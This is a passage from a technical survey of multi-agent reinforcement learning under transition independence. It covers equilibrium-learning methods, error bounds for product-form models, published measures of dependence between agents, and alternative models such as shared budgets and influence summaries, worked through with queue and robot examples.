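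The theorem does not apply when $c$ is zero. This is the case whenever an agent always starts from the same state, as most robots do, because it cannot be anywhere else at the first step. The window algorithm of Jordan and Kamgarpour has a milder condition, which concerns only the states that a best response would visit. The problem is smaller in the transmission game, where a queue is full with probability at least 0.135 whatever its user does. Even there, the first term is about $7\times10^{15}$ for $\epsilon=0.1$, mostly because of the high powers of $H$ and $1/\epsilon$.

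To estimate the averaged reward with the paper's formula, an agent must be able to work out what each action would have earned against the other agents' recorded states and actions. This is not a problem in the covering game, because the reward depends only on positions. In the transmission game, a user who waited would have to know whether the other user transmitted. An agent that sees only the rewards it receives must instead average over the steps on which it took the action in question, so it has to keep trying every action occasionally, as the players in Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm do.

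### Rivals with arbitrary rewards: learning occupancy measures

If the rewards have no potential, soft policy iteration loses its guarantee. Methods based on occupancy measures still work to some extent, because they use only the independence of the chains. As in the linear program described earlier, a player's long-run average reward is linear in its own occupancy measure $\rho_i$ when the other players' policies are fixed. Each player can therefore repeatedly choose a point $\rho_i$ from a polytope, moving it slightly in the direction of higher reward after each observation.

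Etesami's 2024 method does this for players who know their own transition laws. They hold their policies fixed for an episode, estimate the averaged reward, and then update together. A second 2024 paper, by Qin and Etesami, removed the need to know the transition laws but kept the episodes, and all players needed a signal marking the end of each one. Rival transmitters would have no obvious way to send such a signal.

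The October 2026 paper by Etesami removes both the episodes and the signal. At every time step, each player does the following:

1. It observes its local state and draws an action from its current policy, which it computes as $\hat\rho_i(s_i,a_i)/\sum_{a}\hat\rho_i(s_i,a)$ from its current estimate $\hat\rho_i$.
2. It receives a reward $r$ and estimates the averaged reward as $r/\hat\rho_i(s_i,a_i)$ for the pair it has just visited and 0 for all others.
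3. It records its next state. When the number of visits to the current pair reaches a power of two, it also recalculates the range of transition laws that fit its records.
4. It moves its estimate a small step towards higher estimated reward, then replaces it with the nearest occupancy measure that fits some transition law in this range and gives every pair a share of at least $\delta$.

The division in step 2 corrects for how rarely the player visits each pair. If a user sends a packet in 10% of steps and receives 0.65 each time, the estimate is 6.5 in those steps and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.65. The minimum share $\delta$ limits the estimates to below $1/\delta$ and makes the player keep exploring. Step 4 is a form of mirror descent, which combines a step along an estimated gradient with a penalty for moving far.

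Learning in this way makes the players' states slightly dependent, even though their transitions are decoupled, because each player's policy reflects its past rewards, which depended on what the others did. Etesami's proof shows that this dependence is small if the learning steps are small. The policies then hardly change over a short window, but the window is long enough for each chain's state to become nearly independent of where it started. The joint state distribution therefore stays close to the product of the players' individual distributions.

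### From regret to a coarse correlated equilibrium

A player's regret compares its policies over time with the best single policy it could have used throughout, given what the others did. Let $\pi^t$ be the players' policies at time $t$. Etesami proves that, with high probability,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t)-V_i(\pi^t)\big]\le\epsilon_T$$

for every player $i$ and every fixed stationary policy $\pi_i'$ that respects the minimum share $\delta$. The bound $\epsilon_T$ falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Dropping the restriction on $\pi_i'$ adds an error that vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks.

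In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. One way to produce such behaviour is to draw a set of policies at random, one per player, and let each player follow its own. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the draw always gives the same set.

If we draw a time $t$ at random from 1 to $T$ and the players follow $\pi^t$, the left side of the inequality is exactly player $i$'s average gain from committing to $\pi_i'$ in advance. The history of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, up to an error of $\epsilon_T$ plus the error from the minimum share.

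Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak guarantee, because an agent may still want to deviate once it knows its assigned action. Suppose two robots each earn 1 if they meet at site A or B, 0.1 if exactly one of them is at C, and nothing otherwise. A common signal sends both to A in 45% of runs, to B in 45% and to C in 10%. Following the signal earns 0.9 on average. A robot that always goes to A while the other follows the signal earns 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and always going to B or C earns no more. The signal is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a robot that knows it is being sent to C would rather go elsewhere.

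The guarantee covers only average play, so players who stop learning after $T$ steps and keep their last policies may be far from any equilibrium. To reproduce the average behaviour, they would have to store their past policies and use a shared random number to pick the same step $t$.

The previous section's welfare bound for smooth games still applies to average play, so average welfare is at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times that of the best local policies, minus an error proportional to both the number of players and $\epsilon_T$.

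Besides cycles like that of the two alternating batteries, the proof's assumptions exclude goals that a robot never leaves. The theorem also applies only after at least

$$T\ge\frac{256\,S^3A\,\tau^4}{\delta^4}$$

steps, where $\tau$ is the longest expected time that any player may need to visit all its local states. In the transmission game, $\tau$ is about 17 steps, the time that a full queue takes to empty if its user always waits. With $\delta=0.01$, the minimum is about $3\times10^{16}$ steps. Etesami reports no experiments, so it remains unclear how many steps the method needs in practice.

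### When the same method reaches a Nash equilibrium

Under an additional condition called variational stability, the players' current policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks. The step sizes must decrease over time, and Etesami gives no rate of convergence. The condition requires a unique equilibrium $\rho^*$ such that, for all other occupancy measures $\rho$ that the players may choose,

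$$\sum_i\sum_{s_i,a_i}\bar r_i(s_i,a_i)\,\big[\rho_i^*(s_i,a_i)-\rho_i(s_i,a_i)\big]>0,$$

where $\bar r_i$ is player $i$'s averaged reward when the others play $\rho_{-i}$. In other words, wherever the players are, the gains from each of them moving to $\rho^*$ alone add up to a positive number.

The long-run transmission game satisfies this condition. Let $x_i$ be the share of steps in which user $i$ sends a packet, and recall that the largest possible share is $x^*=0.135$. If neither user transmits from an empty queue, the sum is

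$$(0.15-0.35x_2)(x^*-x_1)+(0.15-0.35x_1)(x^*-x_2).$$

The sum is positive unless both users already send every packet at once. A user who transmits from an empty queue loses at least 0.15 per step and changes the other user's term by less than a third of that loss, so the sum stays positive.

Many other games fail the condition. The game with sites A and B fails because it has several equilibria. A game with a unique equilibrium also fails if a player has another policy that does equally well against the others' equilibrium policies, because every term in the sum is zero when that player alone switches to it. Since each player's reward is linear in its own occupancy measure, a player that randomises by choice between two actions always has such a policy. The condition therefore rules out games such as matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them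 to differ.

For two players with directly opposed interests and a known model, the linear program mentioned earlier finds an equilibrium, whether or not it is randomised. According to Etesami's review, Qiu and colleagues (2021) gave a learning method for such games with independent chains, but each player must know the opponent's past strategies. The review lists two recent results that combine independent chains with a potential: Jordan and Kamgarpour's window algorithm and a result by Nakhleh and colleagues (2025) on fictitious play, in which players respond to the others' average past behaviour. Fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in the limit if the players' rewards also include a penalty for controlling their chains.

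### Methods compared

| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage set algorithm (Becker and colleagues) | A team, a known model and a short list of joint rewards; agents see their own states | The best local policies | Work grows exponentially with the number of joint rewards per agent |
| Heuristic search (Dibangoye and colleagues) | A team and a known model; agents see their own states | Within a chosen $\epsilon$ of the best local policies | Very large joint state spaces |
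| Conditional return graphs (Scharpff and colleagues) | A team and a known model; agents see the whole state | The best fully informed policies | Frequent or recurring interactions |
| Greedy planning | A team, a known model and a reward with diminishing returns | At least half of the optimum | Rewards that penalise collisions |
| Soft policy iteration (Zhang and colleagues) | A potential at every step and simultaneous learning; agents see their own states and can evaluate actions they did not take | One of the policies along the way is an approximate Nash equilibrium | States that some policy rarely or never visits; the equilibrium may be a poor one |
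| Soft policy iteration with windows (Jordan and Kamgarpour) | The same potential, with noisy readings of each agent's own state and beliefs that forget the past | The same, against deviations with full memory | Absorbing states; slow forgetting |
| Mirror descent on occupancy measures (Etesami) | Any rewards; tasks without an end; chains that forget their starting state; agents see their own states and rewards | Average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$; current policies approach a Nash equilibrium under variational stability | Absorbing or cyclic chains; no guarantee for the final policies if the equilibrium is randomised or not unique |

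## When independence holds only roughly, or fails

A model with decoupled transitions can still be useful when agents affect each other's transitions, if the effect is weak or rare. A short calculation shows how weak or rare it must be. When the error is too large, several other models keep part of the transition function's product form.

### How far off a value can be

Let $P$ be the true joint transition law and $\hat P$ the product model. Suppose that the two differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation distance at every joint state and action, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Now run both systems side by side, with the same policies and the same starting state. For two distributions at distance $\eta$, one can always draw a sample from each in such a way that the samples differ with probability only $\eta$. As long as the two runs agree, each transition therefore separates them with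 probability at most $\eta$. Step $h$ comes after $h-1$ transitions, so the runs have separated by then with probability at most $(h-1)\eta$. A separation changes the reward at that step by at most 1, which gives

$$|V_i(\pi)-\hat V_i(\pi)|\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}(h-1)\,\eta=\eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The bound grows with the square of the run's length because an early error can affect every later reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a fixed length, the same argument gives a bound of $\eta\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

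An equilibrium of the model is an approximate equilibrium of the real system. Let $B$ bound the difference between an agent's predicted and real returns. An agent that deviates earns at most $B$ more than the model predicts, and an agent that keeps to its equilibrium policy earns at most $B$ less than the model predicts. Since the model predicts no gain from deviating, the real gain is at most $2B$.

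In the transmission game with real collisions, a packet gets through with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8 when both users transmit. Both queues then stay full with probability 0.64, compared with 0.04 under the product model, and $\eta=0.6$. Over six steps the bound is $0.6\times15=9$. With rewards of at most 1, no user can collect more than 6 in that time, so the bound is uninformative.

It is this weak because it assumes a collision at every step. Let $\eta(s,a)$ be the distance between the two laws at one particular joint state and action. Until the runs separate, they visit whatever the product model visits, and a separation at step $h$ can affect only the $H-h$ rewards that follow. Hence

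$$|V_i(\pi)-\hat V_i(\pi)|\le\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(H-h)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the expectation is under the product model, in which the joint distribution is easy to compute. If both users transmit whenever they hold a packet and the queues start from the model's long-run distribution, both transmit in 1.8% of steps. The bound falls to $0.018\times0.6\times15\approx0.16$. The actual error is smaller still, as following the four joint queue states for six steps shows: each user earns about 0.02 less than the model predicts.

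The bound depends a good deal on how the game starts. In the original game, each queue is full with probability 1/2 at the first step, so a quarter of runs begin with a collision and the bound rises to 0.88.

The same formula converts the result of a data test into a bound on the error in values. With 1,100 observations per condition and identical observed success rates, the earlier test could not rule out a gap of 0.033 for one queue, or about 0.066 for two queues together. Over six steps, that allows an error of up to 1.0 if the users collide at every step, but only 0.018 if they collide in 1.8% of steps.

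### Deviations can visit other states

The weighted bound holds for one set of policies. To extend it to an equilibrium, one has to add the bound for the equilibrium policies to the largest bound for any deviation, and a deviating agent may visit states that the other agents never visit.

If user 1 transmits at every step, even with an empty queue, and these empty transmissions interfere like real ones, its transmissions overlap with user 2's in 13.5% of steps instead of 1.8%. The bound for this policy is $0.135\times0.6\times15\approx1.2$. No deviation has a larger bound, because in the model user 2 transmits in 13.5% of steps whatever user 1 does. Both users sending without delay is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the real six-step game, with a gap of at most $0.16+1.22\approx1.4$, compared with 18 under the unweighted bound.

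This is still pessimistic, since it counts every error in the deviating agent's favour. In the corridor, robots that take turns never touch in the penalty model, so the error for their own policies is zero. The two models differ greatly when a robot sets off early and makes contact. But if a real jam reduces that robot's reward at least as much as the penalty does, setting off early is no more attractive in reality than in the penalty model, and taking turns remains an equilibrium. Before relying on the number, it helps to check which agents would gain from the influence the model leaves out.

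### Published measures of approximate independence

Sahabandu and colleagues, whose measure $\delta$ an earlier section described, also give a planning method in which each agent in turn solves a small MDP whose transition law averages over the other agents' states and actions. With $m$ agents, the product of these averaged laws is within total variation distance $m\delta$ of the true joint law. For any policy, the long-run average reward in the two models differs by at most $2\bar\lambda m\delta$ times the range of the reward, where $\bar\lambda$ measures how far a small change in the transition probabilities can move the long-run distribution. If the reward has diminishing returns, the method is guaranteed to achieve roughly half the reward of the best local policies, minus an error of this order. On the collision channel, $m\delta=1.2$ exceeds 1, the maximum total variation distance, so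 the guarantee is uninformative there.

The method did much better than that in simulation. In a robot task it earned between 91% and 100% of the optimal reward. It was slower than an exact solver on the smallest problem but took about an eighth of the solver's time on grids of 100 cells. In a patrol task it earned at least 99.8%, though the coupling there was mild. If two units chose the same location, each one's chance of getting there fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The paper also writes $\delta$ for the factor of 0.9 behind this drop, so a value near 1 means weak dependence in the simulations but strong dependence in the theorem.

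Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "dependence level" for something other than its meaning in the earlier sections. Theirs, written $\mathcal E$, is the largest total variation distance between the true joint law and the *nearest* product model. They study teams whose agents each run Q-learning on their own local states, as if the others did not exist. After enough samples, the team's value falls short of the best joint policy by at most

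$$\frac{8n\gamma\,\mathcal E}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is smaller than the largest possible total reward only if $\mathcal E$ is below 0.0014. Like the simple bound, it is more useful for comparing ways to merge agents than for its numerical value. In a simulated example with three agents, merging two of them left $\mathcal E$ at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, depending on the pair. The agents learned better policies with the pair that gave 0.5 than with either of the others.

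The nearest product model is not always the best one to use. On the collision channel, it gives every transmission a success probability of about 0.46, between the true values of 0.2 in a collision and 0.8 for a packet sent alone. Its largest error is 0.34, compared with 0.6 for the model that ignores collisions. But it is wrong at every transmission, and its error, weighted by how often the real queues visit each state, is more than three times as large as that model's.

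Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, ask when the value of a whole system is exactly a sum of one function per agent. They fix the agents' policies and look at the transition matrix over states and actions. The value splits in this way, for every reward that is itself a sum of local rewards, if and only if the matrix is a weighted sum of product matrices:

$$P^\pi=\sum_j x_j\,P_1^{(j)}\otimes P_2^{(j)},\qquad\sum_j x_j=1.$$

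A joint transition matrix is called "separable", by analogy with quantum physics, if it is a weighted sum of products of the agents' individual transition matrices, where the weights may be negative. Any other joint transition matrix is "entangled". Its entanglement is its distance to the nearest separable matrix, and the error from approximating the joint value by the sum of the agents' local values is at most proportional to that distance.

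Independent agents correspond to a sum with one term, but sums with more terms can also describe some dependent agents. If a coin flip decides at each step which of two users may transmit, their actions are completely dependent, yet the joint transition matrix is an average of two products and the value splits exactly between the users. The same holds when a burst of traffic fills both queues.

Chen and Peng also weight the distance by how often the system visits each state and action. The weighted version is easier to estimate, because one can follow a single simulated run, compute agent 1's next-state probabilities at each visited joint state, and find the local law that fits them best on average. The fitting splits into a small convex problem for each local state and action.

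The measures disagree on simple cases. The first column of numbers is for the collision channel, with users who send every packet at once. The second is for two empty queues that only a shared burst can fill, which happens with probability 0.125.

| Measure | Collisions | Shared burst |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence level as defined earlier | 0.60 | 0 |
| $\delta$ (Sahabandu and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1 |
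| Distance to the nearest product model (Jin and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Weighted entanglement per user (Chen and Peng) | at most 0.03 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is right for additive rewards, which depend only on the distribution of each agent's own state, because a common shock leaves that distribution unchanged. It is misleading for coupled rewards. If users are penalised for colliding, it matters that both queues fill with probability 0.125 rather than 0.016. Jin and colleagues also assume additive rewards in their main results, and suggest treating the rest of the reward as a further error, measured by its distance from the nearest sum of local rewards. In the transmission game this distance is 0.175 per step, even when the queues are independent. Reward coupling therefore adds to the error under these two measures, although the decoupled model can handle it. Someone whose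 rewards are coupled should use the measures to examine the transitions, then use the weighted bound above, which requires no assumption about the form of the reward.

None of the three papers measures dependence in a working system. Chen and Peng's evidence is a simulation of up to 1,800 agents. They point out that the ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft plan successfully with sums of drivers' local values, but the trials at those companies tested the resulting policies, not the accuracy of the sums. The measurements of Wi-Fi collisions by Malone, Huang and their colleagues, described earlier, are still better evidence of how such approximations behave on real hardware.

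### Models that give up part of the product form

If the bound is too large, the choice of replacement depends on where the coupling sits.

| Where the coupling sits | Replacement | What remains of the product form | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on what all agents use at each step | A price for the shared resource | The transition formula, exactly | One small MDP per agent for each price tried |
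| One agent's task has to wait for another's | Event-driven interactions | Everything except the starting times | Exponential if exact, polynomial for a heuristic |
| A few known joint states | Interaction states | The formula outside the list | A joint model on the list, and communication there |
| Wherever agents come close | Groups that change with distance | The formula between groups | Exponential in the size of a group |
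| The same few agents, all the time | Merging them | The formula between merged agents | Exponential in the number merged |
| One agent plans against fixed policies | A summary of the others' influence | A local model with an extra input | Some memory, and a new model for each new policy |
| A network with weak links | Ignoring distant agents | One factor per agent, which includes its neighbours | Exponential in the size of the neighbourhood |

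### Shared budgets

Chen and Peng describe weakly coupled MDPs, in which the transition formula holds but the agents' actions must satisfy a joint limit at every step, $\sum_i d_i(s_i,a_i)\le b$. Examples are a base station with a fixed number of time slots and a health service that can call only some of its patients each day. The usual method, which goes back to Whittle's work in 1988, replaces the limit with a penalty $\lambda$ on each unit used. Each agent solves its own MDP with this penalty, and the planner adjusts $\lambda$ until average total use equals $b$.

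Suppose 100 users have queues like those in the transmission game, and a base station offers 10 separate slots per step, so nobody collides. If sending were free, users would send 13.5 packets per step on average. Sending a packet earns a user 0.15 more than waiting, so the price has to be 0.15, which makes users indifferent between sending and waiting. If a user with a full queue sends with probability 0.36, and a waiting packet still expires with probability 0.06, each queue is full 27.6% of the time and demand averages 10 packets per step.

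Demand matches capacity on average but varies from step to step. With 100 independent users and 10 slots, more than 10 users ask for a slot in about 42% of steps. Averaged over all steps, 1.2 users per step don't get a slot and 1.2 slots go unused, so the local policies waste 12% of the capacity. With 10,000 users and 1,000 slots they waste only 1.2%, because independent fluctuations largely cancel.

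A base station that can observe all the queues can do better with an index policy, which ranks the users and serves the first ten. About 28 queues are then full at any time, because about 9 packets arrive per step while 8 get through and 1 expires. The station therefore fills nearly every slot, and its total comes close to the best that the price calculation allows. No policy can exceed that best total, because the calculation limits only the average number of slots used, which is looser than a limit at every step.

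The users' states are no longer independent under an index policy, since whether one user gets a slot depends on the other queues. Chen and Peng prove that, under standard technical conditions, the entanglement of each agent is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$ for $N$ similar agents. This is because the share of agents in each state hardly varies in a large population, so an agent's chance of being served depends almost only on its own state. The error in the sum of local values grows like $\sqrt N$, while the total value grows like $N$. With few or dissimilar agents, the error of the price method can be arbitrarily large, according to a result by Adelman and Mersereau (2008) that Chen and Peng cite.

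### Tasks that wait for one another

In some teams, one agent affects another only by finishing a task. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Constraints* (Beynier and Mouaddib, 2005) gives the example of three robots in a radioactive area, where one robot may start measuring only after the other two have photographed their targets. Every task has a time window, an uncertain duration and uncertain resource use, and a fixed graph records which tasks must finish before others can start. Each robot's next state depends only on its own state and action, except that it cannot start a task until the preceding tasks are finished.

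Beynier and Mouaddib report that two exact models by Becker's group, the transition-independent one and one with event-driven interactions, take time exponential in the number of states to solve. Their own method is polynomial but approximate. It first works through the graph to estimate when each task is likely to start, assuming that every robot starts as soon as it can. Each robot then solves its own MDP, subtracting from its reward an "opportunity cost", the value that other robots lose if its current task ends late.

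Crossing the corridor can count as such a task, with robot 2 allowed to cross only after robot 1. Suppose robot 1 could first collect a sample worth 3, which takes two steps. The delay reduces robot 1's own reward by only 2, so it would collect the sample if it considered only itself. But robot 2 also has to wait two more steps, which adds an opportunity cost of 2. The total loss is 4, so the sample is not worth collecting. Robot 1 can work this out without a message from robot 2 if it knows the opportunity cost of a delay.

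When two predecessors of a task are both late, the method penalises each for the whole delay, even though either one alone would have made the task start late. It also fixes the order of tasks in advance, so it does not fit problems where whichever robot arrives first should cross first.

### Coupling in known places and at short distances

The interaction states of Spaan and Melo, described earlier, are enough to model agents that meet only in known places. If the list of these states is empty, the model is a set of separate MDPs, and if it contains every joint state, the model is an ordinary Markov game. Suppose the three-cell corridor connects two halls and each robot has 103 possible positions. A full joint model has 10,609 states. With interaction states, the planner needs two 103-state MDPs and a 25-state joint model for when each robot is in one of the three cells or at one of the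 two entrances.

The list of states where the robots coordinate has to include the corridor's entrances. If it contained only the states with both robots inside the corridor, they would start to coordinate when one of them already had to back out. This mistake caused the poor score on one of Spaan and Melo's maps, and coordinating one cell earlier fixed it. Planning is also only approximate, because the value of an action splits into a part for the robot's own task and a part for the interaction, but both parts still depend on what the two robots do together.

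For robots that may meet anywhere, a list of places is less convenient than a rule about distance. In the 2024 model of DeWeese and Qu, agents affect one another's rewards within a distance $\mathcal R$ and can communicate within a larger distance $\mathcal V$, directly or through a chain of others. No agent moves more than one unit per step. Two agents more than $\mathcal V$ apart therefore cannot affect each other for the next

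$$c=\Big\lfloor\frac{\mathcal V-\mathcal R}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

steps, and for that long each group can plan as if the rest did not exist. If each group always takes the first step of its best $c$-step plan, the loss compared with agents who see everything is at most $2\gamma^{c+1}/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward per step. The loss falls exponentially as visibility grows, and DeWeese and Qu construct an example in which no policy with the same visibility does better by more than a constant factor.

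Transitions in that model are still decoupled, but *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) lets agents within distance $\mathcal R$ affect one another's movement, so its model can represent one robot blocking another. The product formula holds only between groups. The loss still falls exponentially, but with a much larger constant that grows with the number of agents.

The constants in these bounds matter in practice. Suppose two robots can block each other in a corridor, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mathcal R=2$ because robots two cells apart may try to enter the same cell. To guarantee a loss below 10% of the largest possible total reward, the 2024 bound for coupled rewards requires a visibility of 58 cells, and the 2025 bound for coupled movement requires 148. Robots in a short corridor can already see all of it, so the guarantee adds nothing there.

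For robots that see only a few cells, the 2025 paper relies on simulation. Policies without memory often got stuck, because an agent that lost sight of another acted as though the other had gone. Agents that kept estimating where the others were did better in most of the eleven small grid worlds, although their estimates misled them in some cases.

The model saves computation by counting only positions within a group. On a 100 × 100 grid with a visibility of 5 cells, two robots have at most about 2.4 million group states, compared with 100 million joint positions. The number of group states still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, so the model works better for robots that spread out than for robots that crowd together.

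### Merging the agents that matter most

If the same few agents affect each other at every step, the planner can treat them as one agent. On the collision channel, the merged agent sees both queues, and when both are full it sends one packet and holds the other. Each user then earns about 0.520 per step on average, compared with 0.508 if both send at once and collide. The merged problem grows quickly with the number of users, from four joint queue states and four joint actions for two users to 1,024 of each, or about a million state-action combinations, for ten users on one channel.

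With several agents, it is best to merge those that influence each other most. Suppose that users 1 and 2 share one channel, users 3 and 4 share another, and the channels interfere slightly. A collision on the same channel cuts the success rate from 0.80 to 0.20, while a transmission on the other channel cuts it only to 0.75. Merging users 1 and 2, and users 3 and 4, leaves an influence of only 0.05 between the groups. Merging users 1 and 3 instead would leave the influence of 0.60 in place and double the size of each agent's problem with almost no benefit. The three-agent example of Jin and colleagues illustrates the same principle, and a table of measured pairwise influences is enough to choose the groups.

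### Summarising the others by their influence

If agents cannot share what they see, one of them can still plan with the local model of Oliehoek and colleagues, described earlier, which takes the others' influence as an extra input. Their paper compares the agent to a waiter, who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it.

On the collision channel, the influence on user 1 is the probability $b$ that user 2 transmits. Suppose that user 2 sends whenever its queue is full and that user 1 does not use its rewards as evidence. User 1 can still learn from its own queue, because a packet that fails to leave probably collided. If user 1 waits, user 2 sends alone, and $b$ becomes $0.125+0.075b$. If user 1 transmits, it first updates $b$ by Bayes' rule, using success rates of 0.2 with a collision and 0.8 without. If there was a collision, user 2's queue then stays full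 with probability 0.8.

| What user 1 has just seen | Probability that user 2 transmits next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.135 |
| A successful transmission | 0.15 |
| One failure | 0.38 |
| Two failures in a row | 0.61 |
| Two failures, then one step of waiting | 0.17 |

Sending earns less than waiting when $b$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43). After two failures in a row, user 1 should therefore skip one turn, after which sending is worthwhile again. A model with decoupled queues could not produce this rule, which resembles how Wi-Fi stations wait after a collision.

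The product form does not hold here, but user 1 still plans alone, using its own queue and one additional number. In larger systems, that number may have to be replaced by a summary of much more of the agent's history. If user 2 also starts skipping turns, user 1 has to recalculate the probabilities, so the method is more useful for computing best responses than for finding an equilibrium.

### Networks in which influence fades

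Many systems are too large to merge and have no isolated groups, such as a long row of transmitters in which each disturbs only its neighbours. Jin and colleagues describe work on such networks in which each agent considers only the agents within $\kappa$ links and treats the rest as negligible.

One case in which this is safe is easy to derive. Suppose that an agent's next state depends on its own and its neighbours' current states, with no common shocks. A difference in the state of an agent $d$ links away then needs $d$ steps to arrive. Let $c_{ij}$ be the largest total variation distance by which a change in agent $j$'s state can shift agent $i$'s next state, with $c_{ii}$ for the agent's own state, and let $\rho$ be the largest sum $\sum_j c_{ij}$ for any agent. If two copies of the network differ only beyond distance $d$, agent $i$'s state differs between them at step $t$ with probability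 at most $\rho^t$, and not at all before step $d$. If its reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on its own state and action, its value therefore changes by at most

$$\sum_{t\ge d}(\gamma\rho)^t=\frac{(\gamma\rho)^d}{1-\gamma\rho}\qquad\text{if }\gamma\rho<1.$$

If the reward also depends on the neighbours, the influence arrives one step earlier.

In a row of users who send whenever they hold a packet, suppose that interference from either or both neighbours lowers the success rate from 0.80 to 0.75. Each neighbour's queue can shift a user's next state by 0.05, and the user's own queue can shift it by 0.125. Adding the effects of both neighbours and the user's own queue gives $\rho=0.225$. With $\gamma=0.9$, differences three or more links away change a user's value by at most about 0.01, out of a possible 10. If a collision lowers the success rate to 0.20 instead, the same sum gives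 $\rho=1.875$, and the calculation no longer shows that influence fades along the row. Only the discount factor still guarantees a limit on the effect, which is at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$ at distance $d$. To bring that bound below 10% of its largest possible value, an agent would have to take account of others up to 22 links away.

A planner that includes users up to two links away on each side must consider five queues, or 32 joint states, for each user, regardless of the length of the row. Those users have to exchange information, whereas the independent learners of Jin and colleagues exchange none and accept the error caused by the dependence between them.
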